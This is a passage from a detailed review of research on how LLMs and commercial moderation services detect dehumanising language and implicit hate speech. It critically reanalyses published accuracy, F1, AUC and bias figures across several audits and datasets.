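The F1 scores look better than this. In the comparison with other hate, 14 of the 20 F1 scores for dehumanisation are in the 60s. But consider a program that answers "dehumanising" to everything. Half of the 1,812 entries are dehumanising, so its precision is 0.5. It misses none of them, so its recall is 1. Its F1 is therefore

2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.667, or 66.7%.

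An F1 of 67% on this set is thus possible without any ability to distinguish dehumanisation from other hate. The next table compares the program with six of the model settings. The shares of entries flagged are calculated from the accuracy and F1 scores published by Saffari and colleagues.

| Setting | Dehumanising entries flagged | Other hate flagged | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "dehumanising" | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
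| Claude, no examples | 97% | 88% | 54.2% | 67.8% |
| Claude, examples, "blatant" only | 92% | 35% | 78.4% | 81.0% |
| Claude, examples, "blatant" or "subtle" | 98% | 91% | 53.9% | 68.0% |
| Qwen, examples, "blatant" only | 68% | 31% | 68.4% | 68.3% |
| Mistral, no examples | 89% | 74% | 57.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, no examples | 81% | 82% | 49.5% | 61.7% |

Claude without examples and Qwen with examples had almost the same F1, but Claude flagged nearly every entry, while Qwen flagged dehumanising entries more than twice as often as other entries.

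GPT-4.1 mini's results look more like a fault in the experiment than a failure to understand the text. On the mixed set, with the simple prompt, it flagged 70% of both the dehumanising entries and the others, although more than half of the others were harmless. When the prompt included examples and only "blatant" counted as a flag, it flagged 47% of each. Matching answers to the wrong entries would produce this pattern, though Saffari and colleagues report no such problem. The model did better than chance in a later task on the same entries.

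### "Blatant" and "subtle"

When "subtle" counted as a yes, Claude's accuracy in telling dehumanising entries apart from other hate fell from 78.4% to 53.9%. The published scores imply that Claude answered "subtle" for about 57 dehumanising entries, which changed from misses to correct detections, and about 502 other entries, which became false alarms.

Some of the 502 may be reasonable answers. One derogatory entry in the dataset describes a man as uneducated, "like most" members of his group. Under Haslam's theory, denying a whole group refinement or higher thought is a mild form of dehumanisation, so someone who knew the theory could reasonably answer "subtle". That answer would still count as wrong, because the dataset allows only one type per entry and the annotators chose derogation.

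For the same reason, the study can't measure recall for subtle dehumanisation. Doing so requires a count of the subtle cases, but the gold labels don't divide the 906 entries into blatant and subtle, and other subtle cases are probably labelled "animosity". Claude's recall of 92% is for all 906 entries, and the dataset's definition of dehumanisation, which mentions insects, germs and rats, suggests that many of them are explicit.

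The missed examples suggest that indirect comparisons are harder to detect. Saffari and colleagues cite a riddle about whether a dog or a [GROUP] is smarter, which went undetected under two of the three prompts. They also observe that models often miss a comparison with animals when the writer only implies it.

Claude's accuracy against other hate also depended on the choice of examples, falling from 78.4% to 71.5% when the researchers replaced the five examples with another five. The second set included a post calling migrants "invaders" and another that proposed treating people like guinea pigs. With this set, Claude missed fewer dehumanising entries (about 45, down from 73) but raised more false alarms (about 472, up from 318). The looser examples apparently led it to apply the word "dehumanising" more loosely.

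### Where the errors fall

False alarms far outnumbered misses. At their best settings, Claude had 318 false alarms and 73 misses, and Mistral had 667 and 97.

| Gold label | Entries | Claude answered "dehumanising" | Mistral answered "dehumanising" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogation | 652 | 283 (43%) | 523 (80%) |
| Animosity | 209 | 18 (9%) | 108 (52%) |
| Threatening language | 36 | 17 (47%) | 33 (92%) |
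| Support for hateful entities | 9 | 0 | 3 (33%) |

Both models tended to treat open aggression as dehumanisation. Claude did so with a threat to beat someone up and a demand that women shut up and stay in the kitchen. Claude's low rate for animosity is partly due to the scoring, which counted only "blatant" answers, though Claude could answer "subtle" for such entries.

In another task, Claude and GPT-4.1 mini had to choose between "not hate" and the dataset's five types of hate. Claude chose the right label for 64.8% of the entries and GPT-4.1 mini for 55.5%. Answering "dehumanisation" every time would have scored 50%. Both models' most common error was to label dehumanisation as derogation, which still identifies the entry as hate. GPT-4.1 mini did this with about a third of the dehumanising entries.

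### Differences between target groups

Saffari and colleagues also compared results by target. Claude's F1 was fairly even across the ten most common groups, with slightly lower scores for trans people and women. The other models' scores dropped more sharply for those two groups and for Muslims. Mistral missed dehumanisation more often when the targets were refugees or South Asians, and Claude missed it more often when they were lesbians or immigrants. Mistral raised the most false alarms for gay men, Chinese people and trans people.

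The evidence for these differences is weak. Gay men, Chinese people and lesbians are not among the 15 most common targets in the test set, and the fifteenth has only 29 entries, so each of these error rates is based on at most 29 entries. The researchers call the errors statistically significant, but they tested only whether each error rate differed from zero. This shows that the models make some mistakes about each group, not that they make more about one group than another. The differences are still plausible, since a model may have encountered many comparisons of one group to animals and few of another.

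The share of entries that are dehumanising also differs between groups. At most 99 of the 187 entries about women are dehumanising, compared with possibly as many as 57 of the 68 about refugees. A model that overuses the dehumanising label therefore has more chances to be wrong about women, even if it treats both groups alike. Dividing each group's false alarms by its number of non-dehumanising entries would remove this effect, but Saffari and colleagues divided them by all of the group's entries.

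### Word lists and a small classifier

Saffari and colleagues adapted the four signs of dehumanisation that Mendelsohn and colleagues had measured in newspapers and applied them to single entries. All four were close to useless, with accuracy across both test sets ranging from 48.2% for denial of agency to 55.1% for vermin metaphors. A rule requiring all four signs at once found only about three of the 906 entries.

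The poor result for vermin metaphors is surprising because the dataset mentions rats and insects so often. The method compares an average of vermin words with the whole text, so one "cockroach" in a long sentence may have little effect. Searching the text for a list of pest names might well have worked better.

Keyword lists can wrongly flag many passages as dehumanising, as Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier (2024) found in *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language*. They collected passages from film subtitles and political web forums that contained the name of a group, an animal or a term of moral disgust, and two annotators labelled 918 of them. A baseline that combined these keywords with the average pleasantness of the words had a recall of 0.75 but a precision of 0.24, so about three in four of the passages it flagged were not dehumanising. HateBERT, after further training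 on most of the labelled passages, had a precision of 0.65, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.59.

That F1 is lower than the 66.7% a program would get on Saffari and colleagues' sets by always answering "dehumanising", but it still shows real skill at detecting dehumanising language. Dehumanising passages are a small minority here (the two annotators agreed on only 55), so the same program would score far lower. F1 scores can't be compared directly between datasets with different shares of positive examples.

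The annotators agreed only moderately on the labels, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The definition of dehumanisation was also very broad, and included any negative evaluation of a group, such as "I really hate [GROUP]". Of the 55 passages the annotators agreed on, 42% contained animal metaphors and 29% contained only negative evaluation. Much of that 29% would count as ordinary derogation under HateCheck's categories.

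Some passages required knowledge that no definition supplies. One called a politician "Newslime", and a reader must know that Gavin Newsom was governor of California to recognise the comparison with slime. HateBERT also picked out a passage that likened ending a relationship to pulling off a leech, though it did not refer to any group.

### Metaphors about immigration

Mendelsohn and Budak looked for metaphors in tweets without assessing whether the tweets were hateful. Their score combined metaphorical words with whole-tweet similarity. To check it, they had crowd workers label 1,600 tweets, with about eight people labelling each one. Each worker judged a single kind of metaphor, such as water or vermin.

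The workers often disagreed. Their alpha was 0.32, compared with 0.67 for two of the study's authors on a pilot set of 80 tweets. Mendelsohn and Budak therefore recorded the share of workers who thought each tweet metaphorical, instead of giving it a yes-or-no label, and tested the method with different cut-offs.

The evaluation measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a metaphorical tweet gets a higher score than a non-metaphorical one, so 0.5 is guessing. The GPT-4o version scored 0.68 when a tweet counted as metaphorical if at least one worker in ten labelled it so, 0.73 when the threshold was three in ten, and 0.87 when it was nine in ten. The method did much better on metaphors that nearly everyone noticed, so many of its apparent errors are on tweets that people also disagreed about.

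The prompt also made a large difference. Adding a definition of metaphor and short descriptions of the seven kinds to the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.64 to 0.70 at the three-in-ten cut-off, before the whole-tweet measure was added. The same additions lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score from 0.66 to 0.51, which is close to chance.

Mendelsohn and Budak then applied the method with GPT-4o to 400,000 American tweets about immigration from 2018 and 2019. Conservative authors scored higher on all seven kinds of metaphor. The difference was largest for war and water and smallest for parasites, vermin and animals. Among liberals, those further to the left used more of these creature metaphors than moderates did. Tweets with creature metaphors also got more retweets, especially when the author was liberal.

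To help explain these results, the researchers read the 25 highest-scoring liberal tweets for each kind of metaphor and found that not all were attacks. Some users used the metaphor straightforwardly, as in a "wave" of migrants. Others protested that the authorities were hunting and caging people like animals, or condemned politicians by quoting their references to "rats" and an "infestation". Others used the insult against their opponents, and one called Melania Trump a "tick". A moderation system that flagged every animal metaphor would remove the protests and the criticism along with the abuse.

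Otmakhova, Guida and Frermann (2026), in *Not all ANIMALs are equal*, reanalysed the same collection of tweets to see how conservative and liberal metaphors differ. Within the animal metaphor, conservative tweets tended to use words such as "nest", "swarm" and "paws", while liberal tweets tended to use "prey", "predatory" and "animals", often to object to how immigrants were being treated. The specific word therefore gives information about the author's attitude that the general category doesn't, although a single tweet could go against the tendency.

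They also found that LLMs have trouble with the basic task of identifying metaphorical words. On a collection where about 22% of the test words were metaphorical, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 had F1 scores of 0.33 and 0.34. Marking every word as a metaphor would have scored 0.36. A much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.77, but it had learned that collection's labelling conventions, while the LLMs had received no examples. On two other collections, which tested only verbs, the LLMs did as well as the small model or slightly better.

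Otmakhova and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4.0 to analyse the water metaphors in tweets that were unlikely to contain any. It produced nearly the same analysis as it had for tweets that did contain them, and its supporting examples either had no water metaphor or didn't appear in the tweets. Asking an LLM "How does this post compare [GROUP] to animals?" may likewise produce an answer even when the post makes no such comparison, so "What does the writer think of [GROUP]?" is a safer question.

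Nearly all of this work is on English. One exception is *A Computational Analysis of the Dehumanisation of Migrants from Syria and Ukraine* (Caporusso, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024), which found that Slovene newspapers used less dehumanising language about Ukrainian migrants than about other migrants. However, it measures a trend in coverage, not how well a system classifies single posts.

### Recognising hate and naming dehumanisation

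Identifying dehumanisation need not be especially hard when the definitions are clear. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman, 2026) examines six kinds of hostile rhetoric in posts from TikTok, Truth Social and Twitter/X during the 2024 American presidential election. Two trained annotators and several open models labelled posts using the same definitions. The best model, Qwen3-14B, found 30 of 33 dehumanising posts and wrongly flagged 12 of 67 others, for a recall of 0.91, a precision of 0.71 and an F1 of 0.80.

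Scapegoating had a higher F1, 0.84, but 61 of its 100 test posts were positive. Always answering yes would have scored 0.76 for scapegoating and only 0.50 for dehumanisation. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement between two raters with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By this measure, Qwen3-14B agreed with the gold labels more closely on dehumanisation (0.68) than on any of the other five kinds. The human annotators also agreed with each other most on dehumanisation (0.82, against 0.43 for scapegoating).

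The test probably overstates the model's performance somewhat. Gerard and colleagues used GPT-5 to find likely examples before the annotators saw them, so dehumanisation that GPT-5 overlooked is probably scarce in the sample. They also dropped posts on which the annotators couldn't resolve their disagreement. Both steps would tend to remove subtle cases.

Written rules also seem to help people. For *Counter with Evidence!*, Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty (2026) had six annotators sort hateful posts into five types. In a pilot with 500 posts, one of the difficult distinctions was between dehumanisation and other hate that makes no factual claim. The team then wrote definitions and rules for overlapping cases, and in the main round the average pairwise kappa was about 0.92.

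The most direct evidence that recognising hate and naming dehumanisation are separate tasks comes from Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*. They gave nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same ten questions about social media comments that thousands of people had already answered. One was whether the comment dehumanised a group, and another was whether it contained hate speech. They analysed the answers with a Rasch model, a statistical method that separates how hateful a comment is from how strict the rater is:

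log(probability of answer *k* / probability of answer *k* − 1) = θ − δ − α − τ − μ

Here *k* is the more hateful of two neighbouring answers, such as "strongly agree" and "agree", and τ is the extra step between them. The comment's hatefulness is θ, the question's difficulty is δ, and the rater's general strictness is α. The last term, μ, shows whether a model is stricter on one question than its general strictness would predict.

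All nine models were more ready than the median person to find a comment hateful in some respect. For the hate speech question, μ was negative for every model, so they said yes even more readily than their other answers predicted. For the dehumanisation question, μ was generally positive, which means the models said yes less readily than predicted. In one comment, the writer swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. Of the human raters, 65.2% said this was dehumanising, compared with two of the nine models.

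Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the more severe questions literally but label almost any negative remark near a group's name as hate speech. On a strict definition of dehumanisation, the models' answer about the immigrant is the better one, since the insult doesn't present anyone as less than human. That answer would still count as a miss if the gold label were the majority's view.

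Their results across all ten questions also differ by target group. Every model was more likely to find hatefulness in comments about Muslims than expected from its general strictness, and most were less likely to find it in comments about gay people. The second result conflicts with Mistral's many false alarms for gay men, so neither pattern should be taken as a fixed property of LLMs.

Recognising dehumanising content as hate is therefore a different task from naming it as dehumanisation, and the two differ in difficulty. A model can flag "[GROUP] are vermin" as hate simply because it is hostile. To name it correctly, the model must also distinguish dehumanisation from other insults as the annotators did, and that distinction varies between studies. Low scores for naming are poor evidence that such posts escape moderation, because a model may still flag them as hate.

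Even recent models can still fail to recognise a dehumanising comparison when it is indirect. In *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) tested models on images in which cats, pigs and other characters stand in for people in racist scenes. These images show the animal and imply the group, the reverse of "[GROUP] belong in a zoo". GPT-5.5 detected 73.9% of the 4,370 hateful images, Gemini 3.1 Flash 67.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 42.5%. The human annotators had an advantage because they had already reviewed the versions with human figures. When Chu and colleagues had a system turn the characters back into people before judging the image, F1 on a test set that included harmless images rose to 0.96, from 0.86 for the best ordinary detector. The detectors could evidently recognise the racist scenes, but often missed them when animals replaced the people.

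## Audits of commercial and open moderation systems

Many websites use hate-speech detectors built by others. They send each comment to a service run by a company such as Amazon, Google or OpenAI, or run a guard model that someone else trained, and act on the score it returns. The companies publish little about how their services work, but outsiders can audit them by submitting texts with known labels and recording the answers. Four research teams published such audits in 2025.

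### Five services on implicit and explicit hate

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. They classed two of their datasets, ToxiGen's machine-written statements and the posts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, as implicit. They classed HateXplain, which contains short social media posts, and Civil Comments, whose comments average 48 words, as explicit. Each cell below gives the percentage of hateful texts that the service missed, then the percentage of harmless texts that it wrongly flagged.

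| Service | ToxiGen (implicit) | Social Bias Inference Corpus (implicit) | HateXplain (explicit) | Civil Comments (explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 51.9 / 7.2 | 25.1 / 12.9 | 20.0 / 44.2 | 8.1 / 7.5 |
| Google Natural Language | 35.5 / 39.1 | 22.4 / 50.3 | 4.0 / 76.8 | 1.8 / 58.4 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 33.2 (probably about 54) / 5.6 | 53.4 / 9.0 | 8.9 / 41.1 | 25.6 / 17.1 |
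| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 63.9 / 16.4 | 42.0 / 32.0 | 10.3 / 61.2 | 28.1 / 20.4 |
| Perspective | 75.4 / 1.2 | 55.0 / 21.8 | 20.6 / 42.3 | 20.9 / 3.3 |

Every service missed a larger share of the hate in both implicit datasets than in either explicit one. The low miss rates on HateXplain are weak evidence of accuracy, because the services also flagged between 41% and 77% of its harmless posts. Amazon's results on ToxiGen and Civil Comments allow a fairer comparison, because its false positive rate was about 7% on both. It missed 52% of the hate in ToxiGen but only 8% in Civil Comments.

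Some of that gap may not be due to implicitness. A 48-word comment gives a classifier more information than a one-line statement. Perspective may also do better on Civil Comments because Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, published that dataset. Its AUC was 97% on Civil Comments, in line with the 97% to 99% Jigsaw reports from its own tests, and between 70% and 83% on the other three datasets.

OpenAI's printed miss rate for ToxiGen must be wrong, unless the other figures in its row are. Hartmann and colleagues used equal numbers of hateful and harmless statements, so accuracy should be

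accuracy = 1 − (miss rate + false positive rate) / 2 = 1 − (0.332 + 0.056) / 2 ≈ 0.81.

OpenAI's printed accuracy of 70.3% implies a miss rate of about 54%, and its printed F1 of 68.1% also fits 54% and not 33%. A miss rate of 33% would be the lowest of the five services, but 54% puts OpenAI third, just behind Amazon.

The audit describes all four datasets as balanced, but its accuracies for HateXplain are consistent only with about 59% of the posts being hateful. Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025) report the same share in *HatePrototypes*. The imbalance doesn't affect the miss rates, but it makes accuracy hard to compare across datasets.

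### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Perspective missed three-quarters of the hate in ToxiGen, but its AUC there was 82.9%, well above the 50% that guessing would give. Both results are possible because the miss rate depends on the score threshold for flagging text, while AUC measures how well the scores rank hateful text above benign text.

A miss rate is measured at one threshold, the score at which a system flags a text. To calculate the area under the curve (AUC), researchers try every threshold, plot recall against the false positive rate, and measure the area under the resulting curve. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three hateful posts score 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20, and three harmless posts score 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The hateful post scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9.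 At a threshold of 0.5, the system still misses all three hateful posts, but lowering the threshold to 0.27 catches two of them without flagging any harmless ones.

Perspective's scores on ToxiGen seem to have followed this pattern: hateful statements generally scored higher than harmless ones, but most of both fell below the threshold. The miss rates were presumably calculated at a cutoff of 0.5, which the audit used in its word-contribution test. Since Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements, a site could have lowered the threshold and caught more hate with a modest increase in false positives.

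A lower threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. If the hateful and harmless scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 83% would mean that catching 80% of the hate required wrongly flagging about 30% of the harmless statements. A site also has to apply the same threshold to everything its users write. At a threshold where Perspective flagged almost none of the harmless statements in ToxiGen, it already flagged 42% of the harmless posts in HateXplain.

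Proskurina and colleagues found something similar in BERT, a small open model. They trained it on the explicit hate in HateXplain and tested it on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, where its macro F1 was about 43 out of 100. Then they took 500 hateful and 500 harmless training posts from the corpus, averaged the model's internal representations of the posts in each class, and assigned every test post to the class with the more similar average. Macro F1 rose to 71 without further training. BERT had evidently encoded much of the difference between hateful and harmless posts, but its final classification step made poor use of it.

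Both results weaken the idea that a high miss rate on implicit hate always means a failure to understand it. They also mean that much of the responsibility lies with whoever sets the threshold, usually the customer. Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective came with some guidance on thresholds and the other services with very little. Google warned customers not to depend on its scores for accuracy.

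### Group names as a sign of hate

To find out what the services were reacting to, Hartmann and colleagues changed one word at a time. They took a sentence that named a marginalised group, replaced the name with that of a dominant group, and compared the scores:

difference = score with the dominant group − score with the marginalised group

A negative result means the marginalised group's name raised the hate score. The researchers used 34 pairs of neutral names in about 25,700 pairs of template sentences and 9,200 pairs based on HateXplain posts.

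For most marginalised groups, sentences received higher hate scores on average when they named that group than when they named the dominant group. The average increase was 0.24 for "gay", compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". With an increase of 0.24, a harmless sentence that scored 0.30 with "straight" would score 0.54 with "gay", enough to cross a threshold of 0.5. Names for Latin American people mostly scored slightly lower than "white". OpenAI's endpoint showed the least bias of the five systems. The differences were larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, probably because a sentence with an open insult already scores near the maximum.

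The word-contribution test used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the words and the result is the hate score. For a sentence of *n* words, the contribution of word *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where S is a set of the other words, f is the score when all remaining words are hidden behind a mask, and the sum covers every possible S. In a two-word text, suppose "gay" alone scores 0.35, "neighbour" alone 0.05, both together 0.30 and neither 0.05. Adding "gay" raises the score by 0.30 if it comes first and by 0.25 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 0.275. The number of sets doubles with each extra word, which is why this test alone took over a million queries even though the researchers applied it only to the services' errors.

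Group names such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Jews" contributed heavily to false alarms. In the missed posts, pleasant words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores. This is consistent with a system that relies on individual words, but it doesn't show how the services handle posts they classify correctly. Missed posts have low scores by definition, so some of their words had to appear to lower the score.

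Two of the researchers also read a sample of 1,086 misses and coded each by its likely reason. The table shows the most relevant codes as a percentage of each service's misses.

| Code | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit hate | 23 | 19 | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Target named in an unusual way | 15 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Misleading positive word | 4 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
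| Not hateful, in the coder's view | 12 | 12 | 11 | 7 | 11 |
| Unsure | 13 | 18 | 18 | 12 | 12 |

For each service, the coders rejected or were unsure about 19% to 30% of the sampled misses. "Unsure" included cases where they couldn't tell why the service had failed, so not all of these misses have doubtful gold labels. Still, roughly one in ten misses was a text the coder didn't consider hateful.

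Relying on group names should help a service flag implicit hate such as "[GROUP] belong in a zoo", though it might also lead the service to flag "[GROUP] work in a zoo". It doesn't help when the writer leaves the name out. For example, one ToxiGen statement links a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. This is obviously racist to any reader who knows what melanin is, but the statement contains neither a group's name nor an insult.

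Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Its recall on this set was high, but a site that removed everything it flagged would also have removed nearly all the harmless statements.

### Slurs as a sign of hate on Twitch

Twitch is a live-streaming site where viewers comment in a chat. Its AutoMod tool uses machine learning to hold back messages, and streamers choose how strict it is. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) set up streams that only they could see and used software to post labelled messages in the chat. They ran the audit in December 2024 and January 2025 with AutoMod's discrimination filters at their strictest setting.

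| Source of the messages | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 19% | 9% |
| Vidgen and colleagues' dataset | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Latent Hatred | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod caught the fewest messages from the two collections of implicit hate, ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus. Shukla and colleagues had selected ToxiGen statements that another classifier scored as toxic with at least 80% confidence, so these were not borderline cases. For the Social Bias Inference Corpus, they counted a post as hateful only if every annotator had called it offensive, and AutoMod still missed four in five of these posts.

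AutoMod's detection of 41% of the hate in Vidgen and colleagues' dataset is the best-looking figure in the table but the least useful, because AutoMod also blocked 41% of the harmless messages. A filter that ignored whether messages were hateful would also block both kinds at the same rate. Annotators wrote many of the entries to mislead classifiers, and they seem to have succeeded completely with AutoMod.

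Shukla and colleagues then used a language model to look for swear words in the missed messages and found none in 89.8% of them. They describe these messages as implicitly hateful, but a message can be explicitly hateful without swearing, as in "[GROUP] are vermin".

A more direct test used 110 offensive posts that contained no slur and that AutoMod had missed. The researchers replaced the group's name in each post with a slur for the same group, and AutoMod then blocked all 110. A slur was therefore enough to trigger the filter in these posts, though AutoMod's change of decision was partly justified because the slurs also made the posts explicitly hateful.

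AutoMod's results on the matching test of harmless text are harder to excuse. Shukla and colleagues chose 20 sensitive words or phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences around them. AutoMod blocked 98.5% of these sentences at its strictest setting and 89.5% at a milder one. Twitch's own guidelines allow such words when the writer clearly means them in an empowering way.

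In the only test of whether AutoMod uses conversational context, it blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages with and without 100 harmless ones mixed in. But the harmless messages were unrelated to the hateful ones, so they would have given even a context-aware system no reason to decide differently.

Open language models can catch many messages of the kind AutoMod missed. Shukla and colleagues gave seven of them, with between 2 and 70 billion parameters, Twitch's guidelines and asked them to judge messages from the same sources. Their recall ranged from 72% to 86%, against 24% for AutoMod in this comparison. Their F1 scores were between 0.69 and 0.79, against 0.34 for AutoMod, so they weren't simply flagging everything. AutoMod may perform poorly partly because live chat messages must be checked quickly, but a 2-billion-parameter model is small enough to be fairly fast.

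### Guard models and a pool of doubtful labels

Of the audits covered here, *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) seems to show the sharpest drop in scores from easy to hard material, but it also has the weakest gold labels. It tested the open guard models Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, OpenAI's endpoint, and the team's own SafePhi, which is based on Microsoft's Phi-4. The test data were HateCheck, its machine-written successor GPT-HateCheck, and a pool of ten older datasets with human labels, and the scores are macro F1.

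| System | GPT-HateCheck | HateCheck | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | about 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | about 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| SafePhi | Not comparable | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Machlovi and colleagues conclude that moderation systems do well on machine-written hate but poorly on the subtler hate that people write. Some of their examples support this. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma both passed a tweet whose writer had just seen a woman park a car expertly and called it "a first for me", which is implicit negative trait attribution. OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged that tweet, but it passed a post that contained two slurs and joked about adding a wildlife channel's logo to photographs of the target. That post is explicit as well as dehumanising, so implicitness can't explain why the endpoint missed it.

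The pooled scores are much weaker evidence than these examples suggest. To combine the datasets, Machlovi and colleagues converted every original label to "safe" or "unsafe", which produced some strange results. A tweet reporting that police had fired more tear gas while a crowd called for peace and harmony is "unsafe" because its source dataset classed protest tweets by whether they involved force. A remark about having eaten yellow snow as a child is also "unsafe", as are posts that use a potential slur in an innocent sense. Most hate-speech policies would allow such posts, but this test counts allowing them as an error.

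Because the data come from a mixture of sources, a program could also score well by recognising where each text came from. All 48,823 comments from one dataset, about emotions, are labelled safe, while 98.2% of the 36,050 comments from another, about slurs, are labelled unsafe. Based on the published counts, a program that always gave the more common label for a text's dataset would be right 82% of the time and have a macro F1 of about 0.81. It would outperform both OpenAI's endpoint and Llama Guard without judging whether any particular text is hateful.

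SafePhi could learn such habits because Machlovi and colleagues trained it on 90% of the pool and tested it on the remaining 10%. The other systems did not have this training, so SafePhi's 12-point lead over OpenAI is weak evidence of their relative ability. On five outside datasets, SafePhi's macro F1 was between 0.42 and 0.56, and Machlovi and colleagues put its average accuracy on such data at about 50%. On one of these datasets, which tests for offensive tweets, OpenAI's endpoint scored 0.73 and SafePhi scored 0.52.

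ShieldGemma scored low because the researchers gave it several safety policies in one prompt, and the violation probabilities it produced rarely rose above 0.3. When they supplied one policy at a time, the results were more reasonable. The table is therefore a poor guide to how ShieldGemma performs when used as intended.

Separate tests suggest that guard models can do badly on implicit hate even when the labels are more conventional. Proskurina and colleagues report a macro F1 of 52.1 out of 100 for Llama Guard 3 1B on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, and 49.5 for BLOOMZ-Guardrail 3B on Latent Hatred. Labelling each post by coin toss would score about 48 or 49. Both models are small and were made to check conversations with chatbots, so larger or newer ones might do considerably better.

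In *RTP-LX*, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues had people rate about 1,100 toxic prompts in each of 28 languages for eight kinds of harm, and in May 2024 compared these ratings with those of ten models. Llama Guard matched the human rating more often than any other language model, but ranked almost last on a version of Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance. Raw agreement can easily make a guard model look better than it is, because a model can match people often just by giving the most common rating.

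The models in that study agreed with people fairly well on violence, sexual content and insults, but poorly on bias and microaggressions, which are subtle slights such as saying that someone of a certain background must find a task challenging. The annotators rated these harms on three levels, and the models tended to choose only the lowest or the highest. de Wynter and colleagues think this made the models overlook texts that are harmful only in context. But attacks on identity, which can be entirely explicit, were also hard for the models.

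### Seven systems and 1.3 million built sentences

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested whether different systems give the same verdicts. If they did, it wouldn't matter much which one a site used. The study covered seven systems: the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, the general models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3, and Perspective. The OpenAI endpoint ran omni-moderation, a later model than the one Hartmann and colleagues audited.

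They used a factorial design, which combines every option for one part of a sentence with every option for the others. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", followed by one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase such as "are criminals" or "are a plague on society". It then either stopped or continued with one of 70 incitements, from a call to protest to a call for extermination. The paper gives 55 hostile phrases, but its total fits 54:

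2 × 125 × 54 × 71 = 958,500 sentences

The 71 is the 70 incitements plus the option of no incitement. The researchers added about 379,000 positive and neutral sentences. Because every group appears with exactly the same phrases, a difference between two groups' average scores must come from the group's name. Real posts lack this control because people insult different groups in different ways.

The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's endpoint. The next table shows averages for two of the groups, where the paper gives them.

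| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's endpoint gave the lowest score in the table for hate against "woke people" and the second-highest for hate against Christians. Fasching and Lelkes treat such gaps as inconsistency, but a system that followed OpenAI's definition of hate perfectly would also score the two groups differently, because the definition treats religion as a protected characteristic but not political outlook.

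The raw scores have no common scale either. The general models rated each sentence from 1 to 10, Perspective returned a toxicity score, and the endpoints returned confidence values. By comparing scores with verdicts, Fasching and Lelkes inferred that OpenAI's endpoint flags text as hateful above 0.40 and Mistral's above 0.629. Only OpenAI's would therefore flag a sentence that scores 0.5 on both. The general models had no single cutoff. For some slurs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o flagged nearly every sentence regardless of its score.

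The test sentences range from "Some college students are too sensitive" to demands that a whole ethnic group be wiped out. A good moderation system ought to give these very different scores, so a wide spread isn't necessarily a fault. OpenAI's endpoint had the widest spread, with the middle half of its scores covering a range of 0.747, though Fasching and Lelkes call this less consistent decision-making. The middle half of the Mistral endpoint's scores covered only 0.014, because it gave almost everything a score close to the maximum.

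### Why disagreement isn't accuracy

Fasching and Lelkes constructed some sentences to be hateful but had no human labels for individual sentences. A system's average score shows how strict the system is, not how often it is right. *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, an article from the researchers' own institution, the Annenberg School for Communication, describes a comparison with human judgements as still under way.

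Disagreement does reveal something about error. If a sentence has one correct verdict and two systems give opposite ones, exactly one of them is wrong. So if they disagree on a share *d* of the sentences,

error rate of A + error rate of B ≥ *d*

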